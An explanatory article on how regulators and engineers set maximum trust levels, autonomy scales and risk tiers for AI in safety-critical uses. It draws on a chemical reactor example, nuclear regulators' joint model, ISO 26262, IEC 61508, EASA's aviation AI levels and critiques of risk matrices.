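# Setting maximum trust levels and risk tiers for AI systems in safety-critical settings

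## What does it mean to set a maximum trust level for an AI system?

A maximum trust level, or trust ceiling, is the most reliance that an organisation or regulator allows on an AI system in a given use. The system may be able to do more than this limit permits. For example, a hospital might let software mark suspicious areas on a scan but leave the diagnosis to a radiologist. A carmaker might let a driving system steer only on motorways in dry weather. The owner of a chemical plant might install a machine-learning controller but assume in every safety calculation that it will fail when it is needed.

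Such limits matter most in safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its typical examples are aircraft, cars and nuclear technology.

"Maximum trust level" is not a standard term, but engineers and regulators in aviation, nuclear power, the process industries, defence, road transport and medicine set such limits under other names. The closest match to the phrase comes from work on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as producing text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate", a digital document in which an outside body would state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its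 technical specification and its surroundings.

### The reactor example

For example, an AI system might monitor the temperature of a chemical reactor and predict where it is heading. The reactor's contents give off heat as they react, and coolant carries the heat away. If the temperature rises too far, the reaction speeds up, releases more heat and can run away until the vessel bursts. The plant's engineers could let the AI system warn the operator, let it propose a change in coolant flow for the operator to accept or refuse, or let it make the change itself. A separate hard-wired trip, with its own sensor and no AI, would shut the reactor down when the temperature crossed a fixed limit.

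Keeping the temperature below the runaway point is a *safety function*, a job that some part of the plant must do to prevent harm. *Criticality* is the severity of the harm that could follow if a function fails. Here it is high because a burst vessel could kill someone. If the same software predicted only the colour of the product, criticality would be low, since a bad prediction would spoil a batch but hurt nobody. Criticality determines the *assurance level*, which is how rigorously the rules require a component to be developed and checked.

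The operator and the trip are both *fallbacks*. A fallback is a simpler system, a person or a safe state that takes over when the AI system stops or leaves its limits. Fallbacks affect the *risk tier*, a class of uses grouped by how bad a failure could be and how easily someone or something could catch it. If the plant removed the trip, the AI system's use could belong in a more dangerous tier even though its code stayed the same.

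This is why safety engineers are reluctant to rate an AI model on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue from long experience with critical software that safety belongs to a whole system in its environment, because the hazards are in the environment. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A report on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends looking at the entire system first, and only then focusing the hazard analysis on the AI component. How far a model can be trusted therefore can't be judged without knowing the reactor, the operator and the trip.

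### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for three different things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of the psychology, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior, such as acting on a system's output or letting the system act. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that trustworthiness is a property of the thing being trusted.

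People's trust in a system often does not match how much they rely on it. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes, such as trust, then to intentions and actions, and other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but still has to rely on it. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six empirical studies and concluded that reliance does not consistently fall when people report less trust. The evidence is limited, since only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next, but it is enough to show that a questionnaire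 about trust cannot replace a record of what people do.

Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

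A maximum trust level should be set as a limit on reliance, because rules can do little to control trust as an attitude directly. A plant manager cannot order an operator to feel 60 per cent confident in an AI system, and no inspector could check whether the order had worked. A regulator can require makers to build in trustworthiness and demonstrate it, but nobody would want to cap it. Limits on reliance apply however the operator feels about the system. Engineers can leave it unconnected to the coolant valve, a procedure can require the operator to check a second thermometer before following a proposal, and an inspector can remove the system's contribution from a risk calculation.

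These limits are weakest where the system only gives advice. An operator who accepts every proposal without reading it has in effect given the system control, and people do over-rely on automation. Training and good displays can help, and the ONR report recommends human factors methods so that operators build appropriate trust. The National Academies report does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems that use machine learning. It instead calls for manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use.

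### The three forms of a trust ceiling

The most familiar ceiling limits a system's **authority**, meaning whether it may advise, propose or act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work, sets this ceiling. Reviewers first grade what a system is technically able to do, from C1 to C5, and that grade is an upper bound. They then choose an allowed level, from A1 to A5, by asking whether the risk is acceptable given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the system does only small tasks on request, the application needs a redesign.

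One of the company's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision (A3), but the company limits it to giving advice (A2) because nobody can check its outputs against an independent record of the truth, and engineers cannot undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well. Another system repairs gaps in drilling data. It is more capable, and the company gives it more freedom because people can verify its results and reverse its repairs. The paper reports no error or accident figures for either system, so it shows how a company can reason about authority but not whether that reasoning improves safety.

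Zheng and colleagues also use control commands for an industrial chemical process as their example of actions that people cannot reverse. Their A3 level permits action without approval only if people can reverse it or some mitigation accompanies it. For the reactor, permission to act without approval would therefore depend on whether the trip is sufficient mitigation.

**Credited reliability.** A ceiling can also limit the number that a safety argument gives the system credit for. The usual measure for a protective function is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Suppose that dangerous temperature rises occur once a year, and that the trip has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. With the trip alone, the plant expects a runaway about once in 1,000 years:

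1 per year × 0.001 = 0.001 per year

Now suppose that the safety argument credits the AI system with catching nine rises in ten before the trip has to act. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.1, and the expected rate falls to once in 10,000 years:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

A *claim limit* is the best figure that the argument may use for a component, whatever its test results. With a claim limit of 0.1, the argument cannot use a better figure for the AI system even if it has caught every one of several thousand simulated rises. The multiplication is also valid only if the two layers fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume this. If the trip needed water from the same pipe as the AI-controlled valve, one blockage could defeat both.

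The plant can set authority and credit separately. It could let the AI system work the valve but give it no credit, so that the safety argument relies entirely on the trip. The system could still add risk by closing the valve at the wrong moment. If its mistakes raised the number of dangerous rises from one a year to three, the trip alone would allow a runaway about once in 333 years.

**Operating conditions.** The remaining kind of ceiling limits where and when anyone may use the system at all. The *operational design domain*, a term from road vehicles, is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work. For the reactor, it might cover steady production of one product with all sensors in agreement, and exclude start-up, cleaning and new recipes. Outside those conditions, a fallback takes over. Designers must choose it carefully, because switching off a controller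 does not by itself make a hot reactor safe. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), a set of public workshop slides written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists what they have to consider: how control passes to a person, how quickly that person must act, and whether the plant needs to go to a safe stable state instead.

*Guards* can enforce such boundaries. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as relatively simple protection systems that keep a plant inside a safe region by monitoring a few external measurements. The hard-wired trip is one example. A guard on a nuclear reactor can work from a few readings of flow, pressure, temperature and nuclear activity, much as a doctor can learn a good deal from temperature, pulse and breathing without modelling every organ.

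### Scales of autonomy

Limits on authority have the longest written history. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers might share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Their ten-level scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. Each step on such a scale is an *autonomy level*. The middle steps matter a lot in practice. At one level, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next, it acts unless the person objects in time. If a reactor operator is away dealing with another alarm, a computer at the first of these levels leaves the coolant valve where it is, while a computer at the second moves it.

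A single number leaves out a lot, however, because one system can have different levels of automation for different kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The reactor's AI system might read the sensors and forecast the temperature without help, suggest a coolant setting, and have no connection to the valve.

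Researchers disagree about how well such models predict performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting it. Autonomy scales are useful for recording what a system is permitted to do, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how well an operator and a machine will work together.

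*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts newer scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The choice of scale matters when setting a maximum trust level, because an agent's rating on a task-performance scale rises whenever its model improves, whereas its permissions should change only when someone decides to change them.

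Regulators have begun to draft their own scales, and aviation has one for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Dennis, Lalain and colleagues, 2023) includes "notional" levels. The right-hand column applies them, by analogy, to the chemical reactor.

| Level | Commission's description | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Operator, ordinary controls and the trip |
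| 1, Insight | AI assists human decisions that would not affect plant safety, security or control | AI suggests a cheaper production schedule |
| 2, Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out | AI warns of a temperature rise or proposes a coolant change |
| 3, Operation | AI decides and operates under human oversight | AI changes the coolant flow while the operator watches |
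| 4, Fully autonomous | AI operates, controls and adapts without human intervention or oversight | AI runs the cooling with nobody watching |

Warning and proposing are on the same level of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scale because it combines how much the machine does with what is at stake. The automatic reactor trip needs no human approval, yet it is at Level 0 because it is automation rather than autonomy. Dennis explains that automation performs a specific task by preset rules, as a nuclear plant's protection system does when a reading passes a set limit, while autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Higher levels may call for closer regulatory scrutiny, but the scale is a nonbinding starting point for discussion. For a workshop in September 2026, the NRC was still promising "progress updates on AI regulatory considerations".

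### The argument behind a ceiling

Anyone who sets a maximum trust level must justify it. In many safety-critical industries, the justification is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer the broader term "assurance case", say it should establish how safe the system is (for instance, a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, sustained for 20 hours) and how confident the assessors are in that figure. Confidence of 95 per cent means they expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

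Reliability analysis provides the figure for safety, and confidence in that figure comes largely from expert judgement. Assessors can collect this judgement through *expert elicitation*, a structured method for obtaining and combining specialists' probability judgements. Confidence is hard to gain in machine learning because engineers normally get it by understanding how a component works, which they seldom can for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and deliberate attempts to make the system fail provide very low confidence. They propose relying mainly on something else, such as a well-understood guard, which in the reactor is the trip.

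Feng and colleagues borrow the idea for their certificate. A developer would submit an "autonomy case" arguing that an agent behaves at a particular level and no higher, and the outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

Their proposed way of measuring the level is a less convincing basis for setting a maximum. Testers would run the agent on benchmark tasks with no human help, then add help step by step until it passed a chosen success threshold. An agent that passed unaided would be rated Level 5, the highest. This measures how little help the agent needs, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues call capability. An agent would get the same rating whether it controlled a reactor's coolant or ordered a canteen's supplies, because the test doesn't measure how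 much harm a failure could do or whether anything would catch it.

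## How is a system's risk tier decided?

Assessors place a use in a risk tier by asking how severe the harm from a failure could be, how much the AI system decides, whether anyone can check its output before it takes effect, whether anyone can undo the action, and what else would stop the harm. An AI system that controls a reactor's coolant does badly on most of these. A burst vessel could kill someone, a runaway reaction leaves little time for checking, and nobody can reverse an explosion. The main point in its favour is the safety trip, which is designed to shut the reactor down before the vessel bursts.

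The answers can support different tiers for the same system. If an AI tool recommended a longer interval between inspections of the trip, a mistake could be as deadly as a wrong coolant command, but an engineer would have days to check the recommendation. Tiering schemes differ mostly in which of these questions they include and how they combine the answers. Some tiers are legal categories, such as the EU AI Act's high-risk class and medical device classes, but the engineering schemes show the reasoning in more detail.

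### Four regions for nuclear AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), plots AI uses on two axes. The vertical axis is the significance of an AI failure for safety or security. The horizontal axis is the amount of autonomy, with Insight and Collaboration on the left and Operation and Full Autonomy on the right. These terms come from the NRC plan by Dennis and colleagues. Unlike the NRC's scale, the joint model separates autonomy from the significance of a failure. The last column of this table applies the joint model to the chemical reactor.

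| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | Who decides | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | A person, with AI assistance | AI suggests a colour correction and the operator makes it |
| 2 | Minimal or none | The AI system, with or without supervision | AI adjusts the dye by itself |
| 3 | Could be significant | A person, with AI assistance | AI proposes a coolant change and the operator checks it first |
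| 4 | Could be significant | The AI system, with or without supervision | AI changes the coolant flow by itself |

In region 3, unlike region 4, people have time to verify the AI's output before they act on it. Region 3 may therefore include tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems. The regulators still want a robust verification process, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They also warn of common-cause failure, in which one AI system used at several reactors fails in the same way at all of them.

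Region 4 may include AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. People might be able to verify these outputs in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Either the AI system has to work properly, or something more robust has to limit the consequences when it doesn't, as the trip does in the chemical plant.

The regulators' turbine example shows how an apparently low-risk tool can affect safety. An AI system analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant of a nuclear reactor and determines whether the operator can cut some of the maintenance. It has no control over the reactor. But if the operator cuts necessary maintenance, the turbine may trip spuriously more often. This can cause reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems. A key safety principle is that plants should not put undue stress on these systems. An assessor who looked only at the software's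 immediate output, a maintenance schedule, would miss this risk, so the assessor has to trace how a wrong answer could affect the rest of the plant.

The regulators suggest asking whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. They also consider its benefits. For example, nuclear workers handle some hazardous materials through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. If AI let them step away from the box, the risk of damaging the containment might be negligible compared with the reduction in their radiation dose. In other cases, the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI at all would be very hard to justify.

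The joint paper sets no requirements, and its disclaimer says it is not guidance either. The regulators also do not say how to quantify the risk. Neither axis has a numerical threshold, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a failure is "significant".

Even so, the model has been useful for planning. ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025) proposes using it to move trials gradually from uses with low autonomy and low significance to more demanding ones. The two test cases are interpreting X-ray images of welds and sorting intermediate-level from low-level nuclear waste. ONR's suggested criteria for whether a use is ready include independent safeguards and an understanding of how the AI fails and what happens when it does.

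### Integrity and assurance levels

Older engineering schemes assign an assurance level to each function. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. For a protective function that a plant seldom needs, each level covers a tenfold range in the probability that the function fails when needed. Level 1 runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and Level 4 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

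Carmakers use ISO 26262, which *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its *automotive safety integrity levels* run from A, the least strict, to D. Below A is "quality management" (QM), which brings no ISO 26262 requirements. Slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, list as a strength that these levels, unlike those in IEC 61508, do not depend on component failure rates.

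Engineers instead rate each hazard on three factors:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (almost every drive).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90 per cent could.

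A table in the standard converts the ratings into a level. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the table. If no factor is zero, the level follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a steering failure could kill someone (S3) and the dangerous situation comes up on almost every drive (E4). If nearly every driver could correct the steering (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. If the vehicle has no driver, the controllability rating may rise to C3, which makes the total 10 and the level D, even if the steering software is identical. Khastgir and colleagues note more generally that the argument about controllability changes when a driver is no longer available as a fallback.

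ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, which leaves out an important kind of AI error. A vision system can work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. A low automotive integrity level under ISO 26262 therefore does not mean that an AI system's mistakes are harmless. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed autonomous vehicles, uses a second standard, ISO 21448, to cover hazards that come from such performance limitations.

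Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, sets assurance levels by severity alone, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Van Eikema Hommes suggests that car software could do the same, and that severity could be the only measure wherever nobody has statistically valid failure probabilities. That is a good reason to consider grading AI by severity alone, since CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that no method currently exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The drawback is that a severity grade ignores how often the danger arises, so a function that a plant needs once in a century gets the same grade as one it needs every week if their failures would be equally severe.

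### How reliable would the AI layer have to be?

Where engineers do have figures for the rest of the plant, they can calculate how reliable one more layer of protection needs to be. Suppose that the reactor overheats dangerously once a year, as before, but that its trip is a less reliable model that fails once in 100 demands. The company has decided that it can tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 10,000 years. With the trip alone, it expects one every 100 years:

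1 per year × 0.01 = 0.01 per year

This is 100 times too often. If the AI system is to close the gap, its greatest permissible probability of failure on demand is the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency of accidents without it:

0.0001 per year ÷ 0.01 per year = 0.01

The AI layer would have to fail no more than once in 100 demands, which is the boundary between Level 1 and the stricter Level 2 in IEC 61508.

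Severity affects this calculation by changing the tolerable frequency. If overheating only spoiled a batch, and the company could accept that once every 50 years, the trip would be enough on its own and the AI layer would need no credit. The other safeguards matter just as much. With the earlier trip, which failed once in 1,000 demands, the plant would still meet its original target even if the AI layer failed once in 10 demands.

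A shared weakness, such as a blocked water pipe, would invalidate this result. If it disabled both layers on one demand in 1,000, the plant could expect a burst vessel at least once in 1,000 years, ten times too often, even if the AI system never made a mistake. The plant would need a second water supply rather than a better model.

The result is also a requirement, not evidence that the AI system meets it, and whether a safety argument may claim 1 in 100 for an AI component is a separate question. The company might do better to avoid the problem by using a trip that fails only once in 10,000 demands. That trip would reach the target without AI, and it would fit the engineering standards that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC cite, which call for technology that is as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how it fails.

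### Problems with risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of a calculation. This is a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell gives a priority such as "low" or "high". The automotive table is similar but uses three factors.

In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. This is partly because very different risks can fall in the same cell. If a cell covers accidents that happen between once in 10 and once in 100 years and kill between one and ten people, the expected deaths per year can vary a hundredfold within it.

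A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. The project-management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this correlation is quite common.

For example, suppose a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and labels anything above 0.5 "high" and the rest "low". Risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, and each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is "low" on both, and its risk is about 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has a risk of only 0.065, but the matrix gives it a higher priority because its severity is "high". For these hazards, the matrix is wrong every time it ranks one with a "high" score above one with two "low" scores, so tossing a coin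 would give better results.

Cox's criticisms of coarse categories and subjective inputs also apply to the nuclear regulators' four-region model. Two uses in region 4 could differ greatly in risk, and the model gives no way to tell which is worse. The ranking errors Cox describes do not carry over directly, because the model does not plot likelihood.

People also find matrices hard to read. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people using a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 risk-comparison questions correctly. They did not do significantly better than people who read a short paragraph of text.

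The labels were probably part of the reason. Each step on the axes stood for a fivefold increase, but the labels ran 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the second experiment, changing them to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. This is an easy and worthwhile improvement, although people still got more than 40 per cent of the questions wrong. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, people also tended to favour changes that moved a risk into a differently coloured cell, and those who were best with numbers did this most.

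Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but values them because they bring some consistency and focus to a workshop and produce quick results. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for replacing them with fully quantitative assessment, using probability distributions to represent uncertainty.

For AI, the quantitative option is only partly available, because nobody knows the failure probability of the AI component. The reactor calculation is a reasonable compromise. Engineers quantify the parts they understand, such as the trip and the frequency of overheating, and then work out what they would have to believe about the AI system. A matrix is adequate for a first sort, which might separate the dye controller from the coolant controller, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much protection the coolant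 controller needs.

### Disagreement and pressure to rate low

All of these schemes depend on people's judgement, and people disagree. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examines how people rated hazards in public leisure activities and travel. Assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, which the assessors seldom acknowledged.

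Specialists in vehicle safety seem to have the same problem. Khastgir and colleagues divided 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments into three groups. Each group rated the same two hazards for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking unintentionally.

In the first round, no two groups agreed on the level for either hazard. The researchers then shuffled the groups. In the second round, two groups rated the collision hazard at C, the second-strictest level, and the third rated it QM, which would have meant the makers had no ISO 26262 requirements to meet for that hazard.

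The researchers then gave everyone rules for rating severity and controllability, based on measurements such as speed and distance. In the next round, the three groups again chose three different levels for each hazard. By the last round, they all rated the braking hazard at A but still differed by up to two levels on the collision. They didn't fully agree on braking either, since one group had rated its severity higher than the other two had.

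This was a small experiment, and the participants had less information about the pod than a real safety team would. But their explanations showed that the groups had started from different assumptions about the vehicle and the hazard, which the rules did not settle. Raters should therefore agree on a written description of the use, its surroundings and its safeguards before anyone proposes a tier.

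Whoever writes that description may have an interest in the result. Khastgir and colleagues say the car industry is always driven towards lower integrity levels because higher ones cost more to meet. They did not measure this bias, but the incentive is clear enough, and a chemical company would have it too. If the company describes its reactor AI as "advisory", the system appears to belong in region 3, but region 4 is more accurate if the operator accepts every proposal within seconds.

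Some schemes make it harder for low risk scores to offset a high one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores companies' AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act and reversibility. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. Without this rule, an agent that scored 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else would rank below medium risk, because its average of 1.17 is under the framework's 1.5 threshold.

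The rule can place a low-risk system in a high tier. Long-term memory also scores 3, so an agent that orders a canteen's supplies and remembers past orders would be in the same tier as the reactor's coolant controller. The framework also has no separate score for how badly someone could be hurt. The nearest measure, "blast radius", is lowest for harm that affects a single user, even if the harm is fatal. The coolant controller would still reach the top tier because nobody can undo an explosion, but a rubric for safety-critical uses should measure the risk of death and injury directly.

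Another safeguard is to have a second team rate the use independently and check the first team's assumptions for bias. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it would take. The objection is weaker for a chemical plant deciding whether to let AI control one reactor's cooling, because the plant has far fewer hazards to rate and could lose the whole reactor if it rates one too low.

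## How does the risk tier limit the autonomy a system is allowed?

A risk tier can limit autonomy in two ways. An *exclusion* rule bans AI from any function above a stated criticality or autonomy level. A *scaled-evidence* rule bans nothing in advance but requires more proof of safety as the tier rises. For example, an exclusion rule could bar AI from controlling a reactor's coolant valve once engineers agreed that a failure might kill someone. A scaled-evidence rule would let the company apply to use AI there, and approval would depend on its evidence of safety.

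The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, asks for more evidence the more authority an AI system has and the more serious its failures would be. But under its 2024 guidance, EASA does not accept machine learning at all above a certain criticality.

### The case for each design

An exclusion makes sense when nobody knows how to produce the necessary evidence. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, explains that standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI because they assume that developers work from requirements, whereas AI developers work from data. An assessor can trace each piece of conventional code back to a written requirement, but nobody writes a requirement for each of the millions of numbers inside a neural network. If a regulator asked for the usual top-level evidence anyway, no applicant could supply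 it. The rule would then amount to a ban, but an assessor under commercial pressure might accept weaker evidence.

Exclusions are also easy to enforce. An inspector needs to know only how critical the function is and whether it contains AI.

The main weakness of exclusions is that a disputed risk rating can decide whether anyone may use a system at all. In the driverless pod experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, groups of specialists rated the same hazard up to two levels apart. Where the required evidence increases with the risk tier, such a disagreement changes how much work the developer has to do. An exclusion gives the developer even more reason to argue for a low rating. A ban on AI in critical functions also rules out any AI system that would have prevented deaths there, and it stops engineers from gaining the experience that might justify lifting the ban.

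Scaled evidence avoids these problems by matching the effort to the risk. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should depend on both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. In its example of AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. A company can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by relying on the tool less.

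Requiring more evidence at higher risk tiers works only if that evidence is available and assessors are willing to refuse approval when it isn't. Excluding a component is better while there is no accepted method for judging it, as long as the regulator treats the exclusion as temporary. Once a method exists, requiring more evidence is better because assessors can distinguish a well-tested system from a poor one in the same tier.

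### EASA's levels

EASA's levels build on the four kinds of work in the model by Parasuraman and colleagues. The levels differ in *authority*, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. EASA's 2024 guidance (Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI) covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail and outlines Level 3. The agency's 2026 conference paper also includes a Level 0.

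| Level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Unaffected |
| 1A, augmentation | Helps a person acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically while a person directs it and can check every decision | Full |
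| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself while a person can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts; a person can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at Level 1B. An automatic landing system can be at Level 2A if it decides whether to continue the landing but the pilot can still overrule it and go around. EASA's example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot, talks with them and helps change the plan during the flight. At Level 3A, one person might supervise a fleet of drones and end a single drone's flight after an alert.

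The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2, the person must be able to intervene in every decision or action and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3, the AI system has full authority, and EASA says future guidance will have to consider how this affects accountability.

Some of the classification rules make it harder to understate a system's level:

- If different functions of a system are at different levels, the whole system takes the highest.
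- In case of doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.
- The level is fixed. It reflects the most that the system can do, so it does not fall when a pilot temporarily takes over.

To avoid setting the level too high, EASA also says applicants should classify the overall task that the person and the system share, rather than each small function of the system. Almost all software does something automatically without supervision, and that alone should not put a simple advisory system in a high level.

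### How the evidence grows

The AI level and the function's assurance level together determine how much evidence EASA expects. A virtual co-pilot with serious responsibilities therefore needs to meet more objectives than a tool that sorts information for a pilot who could manage without it.

Every applicant must carry out a full *trustworthiness analysis*, even when other parts of the work are reduced. The analysis describes how people will use the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The applicant must define the conditions in which the system will operate, including what happens when it performs badly.

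Three other groups of objectives can vary in depth. *AI assurance* concerns whether the developers built the system properly. Since they cannot trace a learned model's behaviour to written requirements, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which examines whether the training data are correct, complete and representative, and whether the model performs well on data not used in training. This group also covers recording data to monitor the system in service. *Human factors* objectives cover the explanations users receive and how they work with the system. *Safety risk mitigation* deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully understand how the system works.

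EASA's overall target at every level is that a system containing AI poses no more risk than an equivalent conventional system.

### What EASA excludes

For the most critical functions, Issue 02 replaces this scale with a ban. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only if no part of the AI component is at assurance level A or B, the two strictest levels for aircraft. The equivalent ban in air traffic management covers software assurance levels 1 and 2, and levels 1 to 3 on a related scale.

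The limit is much lower for unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. EASA will initially accept it only at level D in aircraft and at the corresponding low levels in air traffic management. As with the exclusions above, the reason is that EASA has little operating experience with its proposed guidance and does not yet have accepted ways for applicants to show that they meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

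EASA also bars any reduction of assurance level for items inside an AI component. Aviation engineers can sometimes develop an item to a less strict level if an accident would also require an independent item to fail. Without this second rule, a developer might pair a neural network with a conventional backup and argue that the network belonged at level C, where the ban doesn't apply. EASA plans to revisit this second rule when it has more experience.

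This exclusion depends on criticality, not autonomy. An AI adviser that never acts could still be banned if bad advice could cause a catastrophe. A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B could in principle be acceptable if its functions were at level C. This is sensible because pilots can follow bad advice. It also means developers cannot avoid the ban simply by calling a system advisory.

None of this is binding law. Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

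### What the 2026 draft changes

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and consulted on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. With *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only after the system alerts them. With *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system monitors the AI system in place of a person. Delegated oversight is most convincing if the monitoring system is much simpler than the AI system, like the reactor's trip. A monitoring system that used a similar neural network and the same sensors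 could miss the same dangers.

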